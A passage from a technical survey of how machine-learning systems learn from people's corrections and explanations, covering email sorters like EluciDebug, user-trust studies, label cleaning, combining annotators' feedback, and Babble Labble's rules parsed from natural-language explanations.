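*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* drops the assumption about groups and allows any set of possible users. Let d be the smallest limit on mistakes a learner can guarantee when the user is never wrong. In one example, each item is an endless string of 0s and 1s, and its label is the digit at one unknown position. With labels alone, infinitely many positions can remain possible after any number of mistakes. If the user names the feature, the learner knows the position after one mistake, so d is 1.

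To handle a user who is wrong in up to k rounds, the paper's program runs the error-free method and restarts it after d + 1 mistakes, which can happen only if at least one round was faulty. The program makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. For some problems, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. With d = 10 and k = 100, these limits are 1,110 and 908, so each faulty round can add roughly nine or ten mistakes.

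A program that learns from labels alone on a problem with the same d makes only about one mistake per wrong label, plus a smaller term of order √(kd) + d. An explanation can therefore prevent far more mistakes than a label when it is right and cause far more when it is wrong. The worst case relies on an artificial arrangement borrowed from cryptography, in which d named features together reveal the answer but any d − 1 of them reveal nothing, and people don't correct email that way. In the model with hidden groups, an exception causes far fewer mistakes relative to d.

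*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) presents a related theory for comments in ordinary language. It introduces the transfer eluder dimension, a measure that is small when a single piece of feedback reveals a lot about the reward the learner is trying to maximize.

### Explanations that narrow the choice of model

Methods that penalise a neural network for using marked features fit a different theory. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) treats a desired explanation as a restriction on the set of candidate models. The explanation leaves fewer candidates, and labels help the learner find the best of them.

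The learner has n labelled items and k items with explanation constraints. Among the models whose average violation of the constraints is at most τ, it picks the one that fits the labels best. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

err(h*_{τ−ε}) + 2R_n(H_{τ+ε}) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

where h*_{τ−ε} is the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter version of the constraints. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. H_{τ+ε} is the set of models that satisfy a slightly looser version, so a useful constraint reduces the middle term.

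The margin ε depends on the number of explained items:

ε = 2R_k(G) + √(ln(4/δ)/2k)

Here G contains every candidate's pattern of violations. If violations range from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.05, the second part is 0.33 for 20 explained items, 0.12 for 150 and 0.03 for 2,000. Quadrupling the number of items halves it. No single number of items is enough for all constraints, because the first part can be very large when the constraints are complicated.

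Suppose the constraint keeps a linear model's weights within an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of a reference model's. With 10,000 features and data spread evenly over a sphere, the bound on R_n falls to about a tenth of its unconstrained value. Without the constraint, the learner would need about 100 times as many labels to get the same reduction. But the reference model has to be nearly right about the overall balance of 10,000 weights, and the workers in Ghai and colleagues' study typically commented on one. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound improves on the standard one only if the constraint is tight compared with the network's average weight.

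A wrong explanation can still help when labels are scarce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it raises the lowest achievable error from 0.10 to 0.15 but cuts the complexity term from 0.20 to 0.05. Their sum falls from 0.30 to 0.20. With 16 times as many labels, the complexity terms shrink to a quarter of their size, and the totals are about 0.16 with the explanation and 0.15 without it. The explanation now increases the total because it excludes the best model no matter how many labels the learner has. A looser τ would readmit that model but give up some of the benefit when labels are scarce.

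Pukdee and colleagues tested imperfect explanations on two text collections, YouTube and Yelp. They derived the constraints from simple heuristics, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review, and applied them to 150 items. Their method also learned from 500 unlabelled items. In most settings, it was more accurate than the alternatives, which included directly penalising violations of the constraints.

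The heuristics were imperfect, but a program applied each one consistently. The theorem also requires the explained items to be a random sample. But Alice is more likely to explain the messages that annoyed her, and constraints that hold on those may not hold on the rest of her mail.

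## How should a model change as corrections arrive over time?

EluciDebug, the email prototype from 2015, applies each correction immediately instead of waiting for repeated evidence, and it gives users ways to notice and reverse any damage.

### Four principles of correctability

For each message, EluciDebug shows the words behind the prediction, sized by their influence, and a chart of how many messages each folder holds. Another panel lists every word the sorter uses, with a bar for each folder. Kulesza and colleagues set out four principles for letting people correct such explanations:

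- Be actionable. The user corrects the explanation itself, by adding a word, removing one or dragging a bar up or down.
- Be reversible. An undo button takes back any number of changes to the word list, since a user may make the predictions worse. People may also experiment more freely if they can always go back.
- Always honour user feedback. Earlier research on learning thermostats had found that people stop giving feedback to a system that appears to disregard it.
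- Show incremental changes. Green and red arrows mark every rise or fall in a folder's message count or a prediction's confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

The arrows show a user when a correction has raised the sorter's confidence, for example by 9%, even if no message moved. They would not have prevented E-mazing's "wall of red", because they only show changes and do not limit them.

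### A dragged bar that does not fade

EluciDebug's sorter is a naive Bayes classifier that estimates how common word n is in folder c as

P(n | c) = (p_nc + F_nc) / (Σ_x p_xc + Σ_x F_xc)

where F_nc is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages and p_nc is a pseudo-count, normally 1. Dragging the word's bar up raises p_nc. With a fixed pseudo-count, though, the correction would wear off as the user labelled more messages and F_nc grew. EluciDebug therefore recalculates p_nc after new labels, so that the ratios p_nc/F_nc and Σp/ΣF stay constant.

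The earlier "pool" example shows the difference. The word is equally common in folders A and B, and the user's correction adds 20 pseudo-counts to it in A. The last two columns show the sorter's estimate of how many times more common "pool" is in A than in B, assuming the sorter rescales both folders' pseudo-counts.

| Words in each folder | Real occurrences of "pool" in each | Fixed pseudo-count | Rescaled pseudo-count |
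|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 10 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 1.2 | 7.9 |

With r for the first constant ratio and s for the second, the formula becomes

P(n | c) = (F_nc / Σ_x F_xc) × (1 + r) / (1 + s)

The correction therefore multiplies the word's observed frequency by a fixed factor, which is 12.6 for "pool" in A. New messages can change the frequency but not the factor. This is what Alice wants if she knows something her mail doesn't show. But if she was wrong, the rescaled pseudo-count keeps its full effect until she moves the bar again, whereas 100 occurrences in each folder would have almost cancelled a fixed pseudo-count.

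### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations that only let them label messages. The sorter started with five newsgroup messages about hockey and five about baseball, and participants had 30 minutes to improve it using 1,185 unlabelled messages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there) and recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the sorter places there).

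| Average per participant | Full program | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| F1 of the sorter they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 when retrained with all words as features | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Users of the full program also added about 35 words, removed eight and adjusted 18. In the labels-only version, the sorter used only the ten most informative words, which it chose again after each label. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained both groups' sorters with every word as a feature, the labels-only group's did better. But that analysis left out the word corrections, so it shows that 182 labels work better than 47 and gives little evidence about how labels compare with word corrections. After the same number of actions, the labels-only group was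 never ahead.

The controls for adjusting words seem to have led people to label less. Three users of the full program labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages. Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining word adjustments with labels where labelling is quick, and reminding users that labels help.

In the mental-model test, people explained how a sorter would file 12 short messages. Users of the full program scored 52% higher, mostly because they recognised the influence of words with no obvious link to the topic. They could see a list of the sorter's important words during the test, so part of the gain may come from reading it. Few people in either group understood that folder size also matters, which is why the sorter can put most of an inbox into one large folder.

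The experiment compared two whole packages, so it can't show how much undo or the arrows contributed. It was also too short to test what happens when a user's wishes change.

### Trust and frustration

Correcting a system may lower people's opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 online workers 90 photographs on which a simulated face detector made 18 mistakes. One group only said whether each result was right. The other group also corrected the boxes around the faces, and believed the detector was learning from their corrections. This second group trusted the detector less than the first and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70 to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90 to 70%. The effects were small, accounting for about 4 to 5% of the variation in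 answers. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect people remember mistakes better when they have to fix them.

The two groups differed in what they did and what they believed about the detector. The follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tested these differences separately with 107 participants, some from the original study. Believing that the detector was updating made no difference. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the detector had got worse, but they did not trust it significantly less.

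In two further experiments, which were closer to Alice's situation, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a classifier that distinguished history textbooks from computer science ones, and some of them corrected its list of important words. Correcting the list had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All groups thought the classifier was improving, though its accuracy stayed at 80%. The paper's explanation is that choosing words is more subjective than correcting boxes, but this remains a hypothesis because the text task also differed in other ways.

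People may react worse when they can see a model's reasons but cannot respond to them. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 online workers who reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some workers saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Depending on their group, workers could give no feedback, correct the label, or name three better words.

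With a sorter that was 76.5% accurate, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback did the opposite. The two effects added up, so explanations without feedback were the worst combination. With a 94.4% accurate sorter, neither explanations nor feedback affected frustration, but people who had to name words without seeing the words the sorter had picked trusted it less than people who had neither.

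Naming words also made people rate the weaker sorter as less accurate, even though they trusted it more than people who could give no feedback did. This may help reconcile the results with those of Honeycutt and colleagues. Correcting a system draws attention to its faults, but a user may tolerate faults she expects to be able to fix.

She may expect too much, though. Among people who had given the weaker sorter no feedback, 47% expected it to improve, and 53% predicted that it would now correctly file an email it had previously got wrong. Smith-Renner and colleagues did not apply anyone's feedback until after the sessions, so the ratings reflect the chance to give feedback, not its effect on the sorter. When they applied it, 20 labels raised average accuracy to 83.6%, and the suggested words raised it to 86.2%.

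In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) asked 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers to improve a diabetes model by changing its training data. Half chose which variables to include and which range of values to keep. The rest chose among automatic fixes for problems the program had found. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model repeatedly and see the results.

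Among participants with direct control, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% of those with automatic fixes. But only 71% of attempts with direct control raised accuracy, and only 51% of attempts with automatic fixes did. Average trust hardly changed in either group and did not correlate significantly with final accuracy. Some people with direct control became sceptical when their changes made the model worse, and one said incorrect changes to medical data "can be too risky". Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend keeping a record of all changes, with a way to return to an earlier version.

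### Following the user without believing everything

Handling the corrected case separately from the others reduces the apparent conflict between "Always honour user feedback" and treating a correction as evidence that may be wrong. When Alice moves Bob's message to Sports and strikes out "Monday", the program can move that message at once and keep it there. For the rest of her mail, it can reduce the word's weight by an amount that depends on the other evidence.

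Alice may still feel ignored when the next message containing "Monday" goes to Project. Kulesza and colleagues found, in a study of nine students that preceded their 2010 prototype, that people who understood that a program used probabilities still expected it to follow strict rules. A program that generalises cautiously therefore has to show users that it is doing so.

A preview can help the user before she commits to a correction. As she types a possible new word, EluciDebug shows how many messages contain it. The 2010 prototype, AutoCoder, displayed a count beside each rule and highlighted the transcript passages the rule could affect. Both previews show how much a correction could affect, but not whether the resulting changes would be right. A program could help with that by listing the messages about to move and letting Alice check a few.

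Undo helps if the user notices the damage. EluciDebug's undo button steps back through earlier states, which works well for a mistake made a minute ago. But if Alice discovers in May that she should not have struck out "Monday" in March, stepping back would also remove every correction she has made since. AutoCoder let users delete a single rule, which would leave the later corrections in place.

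The program can also show Alice why it did not fully follow a correction. It might display "'Monday' still counts towards Project because 38 of the 40 messages you filed there contain it." Alice could then insist, add a counterexample or drop the matter. The evidence for this option is indirect. None of the experiments above tested a program that declined a correction and explained why, but Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it.

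### Old corrections and changes of mind

EluciDebug gives old and new labels equal weight. Suppose Alice has filed 30 messages about the pool's entry fees under Sports and then decides they belong in Personal. She would have to file more than 30 new ones there to outweigh the old ones. If the program halved the weight of every label each month, the original 30 would count as 7.5 after two months, and eight new ones would outweigh them. But this would also weaken all the labels she still agrees with.

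Word corrections work differently, because a bar's new position replaces its old one. If Alice changes her mind about a word, the change takes effect as soon as she moves the bar. But if she once raised "pool" for Sports and now only relabels messages, the labels change the word's observed frequency in each folder, while the factor from her old correction remains.

Two corrections can contradict each other for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

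| Why the corrections disagree | What the learner should do |
|---|---|
| The new one is a slip | Keep the old one |
| The old one was a mistake | Replace it and sort the old mail again |
| Alice has changed her mind | Follow the new one from now on |
| Both are right in different situations | Keep both and find a feature that separates them |

Alice's clicks may look identical in all four cases. Giving recent feedback more weight suits the third case, but it makes a slip more harmful. A program could instead show her the earlier correction and ask which case applies, though this gives her one more question to answer.

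### Reusing a correction on similar cases

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can overwrite a wrong concept, but only for the item in front of her. Koh and colleagues left open how models might learn from such interventions to avoid similar mistakes. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, added a memory:

1. When a person corrects an item's concepts, the program stores the correction with the item's encoding, the numbers that the network computes just before it predicts the concepts.
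2. For a new item, the program finds the stored mistake with the closest encoding.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, the program applies the stored correction to the new item. Otherwise it leaves the prediction alone.

The threshold controls how widely a correction generalises. Steinmann and colleagues set it as high as they could without the reused corrections lowering accuracy on the training data. The table compares the memory with retraining the model on the corrected items. All figures are percentages, and the first three numeric columns give the accuracy of the final prediction.

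| Task | Original model | With memory | Retrained | Mistakes left alone | Correct predictions overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species in distorted photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 87 | 0.8 |
| Odd or even digits, few nines in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 64 | 1.1 |
| Odd or even digits, misleading colours in training | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 73 | 3.2 |

The memory generalises cautiously, missing most of the model's mistakes but rarely interfering with a correct prediction. Retraining was more accurate on two of the three tasks, by a wide margin when the colours were misleading. The bird task was a fairly easy test of reuse, because the stored corrections came from undistorted versions of the same photographs. On ordinary digits, the few remaining mistakes had little in common, so the memory found no matches and changed nothing.

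The main advantage of storing corrections as separate entries, rather than retraining on them, is that a user can inspect an entry and delete it if it turns out to be wrong. Retraining spreads each correction through the network's weights.

The memory can also help select which items to ask about next by flagging those that resemble past mistakes. For the digits with misleading colours, it ranked a wrong prediction as more suspicious than a correct one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for a method based on the model's confidence. It could therefore find some confident mistakes that a learner misses when it asks only about uncertain cases, but someone has to supply a few examples of such mistakes first.

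All the stored corrections in these experiments came from simulated users who were always right. With real users, the program could apply one wrong correction to every item within the threshold distance. An outdated correction would also stay until someone deleted it, and the program would reuse the closest correction even if a newer one contradicted it.

Steinmann and colleagues suggest combining the corrections from several similar mistakes. If each correction were right 79% of the time, as the Enron students' folder corrections were, and the errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 89% of the time. Alice would then have to correct three similar messages before the program reused any of her corrections.

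## How can corrections from different people be combined and checked?

As with repeated corrections from Alice, agreement between different people is strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose Alice and Bob share a sorter and each judge 85% of words correctly. In the earlier single-user calculation, Alice's statement that "pool" matters raised the sorter's probability for that claim from 0.5 to 0.85. If Bob independently agrees, his statement multiplies the odds by 5.67 again, and the probability rises to 0.97. If he disagrees, his statement cancels hers, and the probability returns to 0.5.

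Bob's agreement adds much less if the same explanation misled them both, for example because the sorter had highlighted "pool" in bright yellow. As a simple model, assume that in a share c of cases the highlighting decides everyone's answer, and that the highlighting is itself right 85% of the time. In the other cases, people judge independently. When n users agree, the odds that they are right are

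[0.85c + 0.85ⁿ(1 − c)] / [0.15c + 0.15ⁿ(1 − c)]

| Share of cases decided by the highlighting | Probability after two users agree | Probability after ten users agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | Over 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Agreement among ten users can be weaker evidence than agreement between two. Ten people answering independently would all be right only 20% of the time, so a unanimous answer suggests that the program's highlighting led them to it. The program could ask people for their reasons before showing its own, but they would then be less likely to notice the program's specific mistakes.

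### Ten votes on each feature

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used votes to repair neural networks that classify text. Each network had 30 learned features, which respond to patterns of two to four words. The repair took four steps:

1. For each feature, the program drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most.
2. Ten online workers chose the class that the cloud was relevant to, or answered that it could be either.
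3. The program switched the feature off unless the majority chose the class that the network used it to support.
4. It retrained the final layer on the original data and left the rest of the network unchanged.

The workers never saw the network's own choice of class, so they could not simply agree with it.

One network separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, a task on which Ribeiro and colleagues had found shortcuts. The votes switched off about 14 of the 30 features, many of which responded to people's names. The average F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts, where the names still helped classification, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects.

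On short biographies of surgeons and nurses, the votes reduced the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. But they made gender bias worse in a classifier for abusive language. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and these features stayed on after the votes.

A single annotator then switched off every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced the bias further for the biographies and reduced it on three of the four measures for abusive language. The average F1 score fell from 0.950 to 0.933 on the biographies and by 4% and 1% on two collections of abusive language.

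One person did better than ten here because they followed a different rule. The workers had been told to ignore gendered words as evidence, but they were asked which class a cloud was relevant to, and "abusive" was a correct answer to that question. Collecting more votes makes the answer to a question more reliable, but it doesn't help if the question doesn't address the problem.

### When two rules conflict

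People who edit rules can contradict each other without noticing. Suppose Alice adds "if the message mentions hockey, put it in Sports" to the shared sorter, and Bob adds "if it is from the boss, put it in Project". The rules conflict when the boss writes about hockey.

Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, define a rule as a condition plus the probability of each label when the condition holds. Two rules conflict if some possible item meets both conditions and the rules give it different probabilities. They list three ways to resolve a conflict:

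- Remove the overlap from both rules. Alice's rule then covers only hockey messages that are not from the boss, and Bob's covers only the boss's messages that don't mention hockey. The training data decide the rest.
- Write a new rule for the overlap that mixes the two sets of probabilities. An equal mix gives the boss's hockey messages a 50% chance of belonging in each folder.
- Ask the two people to agree.

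The first option discards both people's advice wherever they disagree. The second makes sense if one of them is probably wrong and nobody knows which. But if each is right about their own mail, a 50% chance of Sports matches neither person's wishes.

Somebody must resolve every conflict between rules before FROTE can start. FROTE then blends existing training examples with their neighbours to create artificial ones that meet a rule's conditions, and labels them as the rule requires. It retrains the model and keeps the new examples only if they improve a score that combines rule-following with accuracy on examples the rules don't cover. Alkan and colleagues tested it with up to 20 rules at a time, but for some data sets they could not find a conflict-free set of 15 or 20 rules among 500 candidates. A program had made these candidates by randomly altering a model's rules, so the result doesn't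 show how often people's rules conflict.

Rules with probabilities can also limit the damage from an overconfident expert. In one test, the rule was wrong and the training data had no examples of the cases it covered. On a mushroom data set, agreement with the true labels in those cases rose by 0.249 when the artificial examples followed the rule 80% of the time, and by 0.173 when they always followed it. The pattern was similar on a wine data set, but there was almost no difference on a breast cancer data set. The results varied so much between runs that they only weakly support using a less confident rule.

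### Different reasons for the same answer

People may also disagree about the reasons for an answer they agree on. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, analysed rationales from 744 online workers in six groups defined by ethnicity (Black, Latino or White) and age (under or over about 36). Each worker labelled about ten reviews or common-sense questions and marked the words that supported each label. The researchers compared rationales only for items that all six groups had labelled the same way, which left 152 to 209 items in each of three data sets.

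People can choose the same answer but mark different words as their rationale, without any of them being wrong. For example, when asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, people who all choose "bus depot" might mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both. Across the data sets, White workers' rationales were on average the most similar to those of other groups. In the two review data sets, young Black workers' rationales were the least similar.

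Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the rationales with the words that 16 language models relied on. For reviews, the models generally matched older workers better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, with one exception among White workers. A model that agreed with a group's labels did not necessarily match the group's rationales. The overlap between models' and people's rationales averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. There were no large gaps between groups on common-sense questions.

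The gaps are modest, and because only one person from each group marked each item, the study can't show how much people differ within a group. It also excluded workers whose description of their own ethnicity didn't match the recruitment records, many of them listed as Latino but calling themselves White, so its groups are more neatly divided than real populations. Still, if most of a system's annotators come from one group, the "correct" rationales will partly reflect that group's habits.

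### When averaging is wrong

Averaging removes independent mistakes when a question has one right answer, but it can fail for rationales even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three colleagues file the same message under Sports, and one marks "hockey" as the reason, another "puck" and the third "rink". No word gets two votes, so a majority vote discards three good reasons. Keeping every marked word would work better here, but it would also keep every mistake.

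For preferences, such as where to file reminders about the pool's entry fee, personal sorters can satisfy everyone when an average would not. A personal sorter has less data, but it can start from the colleagues' average and let the user's own corrections outweigh it. Suppose 80% of Alice's colleagues' reminders are in Sports, and her sorter counts this as ten messages, eight of them in Sports. After she files ten reminders of her own under Personal, the estimated chance that her next reminder belongs in Sports falls to 8/20, or 40%.

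A developer can check whether differences between people are stable by predicting each person's later corrections with a shared model and with a personal one. If the personal model predicts better, the differences are more than random slips, but they may still be errors. Alice's prejudice against names as evidence is stable, and so is a doctor's habit of missing a certain kind of fracture. A personal model is appropriate when the user decides what counts as correct, as Alice does for her own folders, but not for an x-ray, where the model should learn about the doctor's habit in order to correct for it. When people disagree about whether a hiring model may use age, they need to make one decision together, because neither an average nor a set of personal models would resolve the disagreement.

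### What "probably" means

Combining corrections would be easier if people could state how sure they are. In a concept bottleneck model, a person correcting a concept normally marks it as present or absent, even if they can't see the relevant part of the image, such as a bird's tail hidden behind a branch. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) lets people enter a probability instead.

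In simulations, models trained only on confident answers improved their predictions much less after interventions when the user was unsure. Including uncertain answers in the training data helped, but too much uncertainty made the models worse.

Collins and colleagues also had to turn people's expressions of confidence into numbers. In an existing collection of bird photographs, annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The number assigned to "probably" sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. Corrections were also considerably less useful when a person's doubt was spread over every possible answer, including those the person had ruled out. For example, someone may be certain that a beak is not rounded but unsure whether to call it dagger-like or pointed.

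Researchers asked 89 people directly for probabilities about the features of birds and collected 4,984 answers. Most people were reasonably accurate, but a few were far off. On average, people put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and 0 and 100% were the most common answers. Some of these corrections fixed a wrong prediction, and others made a right one wrong. Because the errors follow a pattern, a learner could adjust for them, ideally for each person separately.

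Pooling answers from everyone who had annotated a species worked much better than using one person's answers about one photograph. Averaging out mistakes probably explains part of the improvement. But the pooled answers also describe a typical bird of the species the model has to identify, so they reveal more about the correct label than any observer of a single photograph could.

### Questioning a suspicious label

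A learner can also check a correction by asking the person to look at it again. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) describes CINCER, which does this for labels and shows the user why a label was flagged as suspicious.

1. A new item arrives with a label that may be wrong.
2. The program subtracts the probability it gives to that label from the probability it gives to its own prediction.
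3. If the difference is below a threshold, it accepts the label.
4. Otherwise, it finds the training example that contributes most to its suspicion, choosing only among examples whose label matches its prediction.
5. It shows the user both items. She can relabel either, both or neither.
6. It retrains on the result.

Suppose Alice files "Pool money due Friday" under Sports. The sorter gives Personal a probability of 0.7 and Sports 0.2. The difference of 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.2, so the sorter flags her label and shows her "Pool money, last reminder", which she put in Personal by mistake in March. Alice sees that the old label is wrong and moves that message instead. A program that flagged only the new message would have left the old mistake in place to cause more false alarms.

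For step 4, the program would ideally remove each training example in turn, retrain, and see how much the probability of Alice's label rises. That would take far too long, so it estimates the effect by choosing the example k with the highest value of

− ∇ℓ(new)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(k)

Here ∇ℓ lists how the model's error on an item changes with each weight. The value is high when fitting the two items would change the weights in opposite directions, so that fitting one lowers the probability the model assigns to the other's label. F, the Fisher information matrix, accounts for how strongly the weights affect the model's predictions. Teso and colleagues calculated F only for the top layer of the network, which was much faster and nearly as good at finding wrong labels.

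In tests on data with 20% of the labels randomly changed, CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than two alternatives, one that queried only new items and one that deleted the old example instead of relabelling it. It detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for other methods, and only about 5% of its queries involved no wrong label. On the four data sets reported in detail, it made between 21 and 58 queries.

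No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether users understand the paired examples or answer correctly. Random errors are also the easiest kind to catch, because they conflict with the correct labels around them. If Alice makes the same mistake every time, the sorter learns the mistake and never flags it as suspicious. A colleague's corrections could reveal it, unless the colleague makes the same mistake.

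### Naming the feature in doubt

A learner can also direct people's attention before they give feedback. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug. People who pay attention to a feature, such as the distance to a laptop, tend to keep it similar in every demonstration. If a feature varies widely, the person may not care about it, or may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to pay attention to it. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take that feature into account.

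Twelve people guided a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, after showing what it would currently do, or after naming the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how well the robot's preferred paths after learning served the true goals. On a scale normalised to the range of possible scores, performance improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 when it made no comment and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour.

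Most of this advantage came from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it assumed that the person had concentrated on that feature and gave less weight to what the demonstration implied about other features. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, naming the feature led to a loss of 0.017. People did change what they demonstrated, and most reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the study gives only weak evidence that naming the feature made the demonstrations themselves more informative. In addition, the robot always named the right feature, which a real system could not guarantee.

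In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two paths was better. The program kept what it had learned about well-demonstrated features and discarded its unreliable inferences about the neglected one, so its questions focused on that feature. In half of the conditions, it also told people which feature to consider. Another 12 people answered ten questions for each task. Focusing the questions and naming the feature both significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's workload, although people showed no significant preference for it.

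Again, the program assumed that people who had been told to consider one feature ignored the rest, so the improvement came partly from better answers and partly from interpreting them differently. This assumption can eventually do harm. In simulations with one neglected feature, learning peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. If Alice answered questions only about "Monday", the sorter couldn't learn how much "hockey" should count by comparison.

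### The cost of asking

People rated comparing paths as much less physically demanding than guiding the arm (3.8 compared with 31.7 out of 100). Total workload was not significantly lower (17.4 compared with 24.2), and people still have to think about each comparison even if they can answer with one click. The ratings for the two methods came from different groups of people.

Teso and colleagues say that CINCER's threshold should depend on how much harm a question does relative to a wrong label. Suppose a wrong label does as much harm as ten questions. If Alice always answers correctly on a second look, the program should question any label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But if she is right only 85% of the time and the program accepts her second answer, the label still has a 15% chance of being wrong. Asking then makes the label less reliable if its chance of being wrong was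 below 15%, and is worth the interruption only if that chance was above 25%.

Collecting feedback takes more work when the feedback is richer or the model is larger. People take substantially longer to give probabilities than plain answers. Ten votes on each of 30 features come to 300 answers, but the language model BERT has 768 features in its final representation, which would require 7,680 answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest asking about larger components of such models instead.

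A program can collect fewer answers by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. If each person independently answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the first two agree 74.5% of the time. The program then needs an average of about 2.3 answers per question instead of three, and it reaches the same 94% accuracy as a majority vote of three. But when the first two people are wrong for the same reason, they agree, and the program never asks the third.

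## What changes when explanation and correction are both in ordinary language?

Alice can strike out "Monday" with one click, but she needs a sentence to tell the sorter that "Monday" should count only if the message also mentions an agenda. The sorter then has to turn that sentence into something it can learn from, and may misinterpret it. If the explanation is also in ordinary language, correcting it may achieve nothing, because a language model can write a sensible account of its reasoning that has little to do with why it gave the answer.

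### From a sentence to a labelling rule

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, built Babble Labble, a program that learns from people's reasons for their own labels. In one task, people judged whether a news sentence suggested that two named people were married. Someone might answer yes because "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. The program uses such explanations in four steps:

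1. A parser with 200 hand-written templates turns the explanation into candidate rules. It skips words it doesn't know and keeps every reading it finds. Each rule votes for or against a label, or abstains.
2. Filters discard any rule that mislabels the example the person was explaining, gives every example the same label or duplicates another rule.
3. The remaining rules vote on thousands of unlabelled examples. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from its agreements and conflicts with the others, and combines the votes into a probability for each example.
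4. An ordinary classifier trains on those probabilities, so it can also learn from words that nobody mentioned.

The third step needs no correct labels. Suppose three rules vote on every message and make independent mistakes. If rule i is right with probability a_i, then

P(rules i and j agree) = a_i·a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j)

If the first two rules agree on 74% of messages, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90%, 80% and 60%. As with agreement between users, mistakes the rules share would make them look more accurate than they are.

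Hancock and colleagues tested the program on marriages, chemicals that cause diseases, and enzymes that act on proteins. Each test used 30 explanations, which took about as long to collect as 60 labels. F1 scores here are out of 100.

| | Marriages | Diseases | Proteins | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules parsed correctly, before filtering | 10% | 23% | 14% | |
| Rules parsed correctly, after filtering | 84% | 89% | 85% | |
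| F1 from 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 | 30.2 |
| F1 from 30 explanations, no filters | 15.7 | 39.8 | 38.2 | 31.2 |
| F1 from 30 explanations, with filters | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| F1 from 30 explanations, perfect parser | 49.8 | 43.2 | 47.4 | 46.8 |

Hancock and colleagues simulated a perfect parser by hand and found that it would have raised the average by only 0.2. Most misreadings never reached the classifier, because a wrong rule usually either mislabels its own example or gives every example the same label. The misreadings that did reach it were, on average, within 2.5 percentage points of the accuracy of the correct readings.

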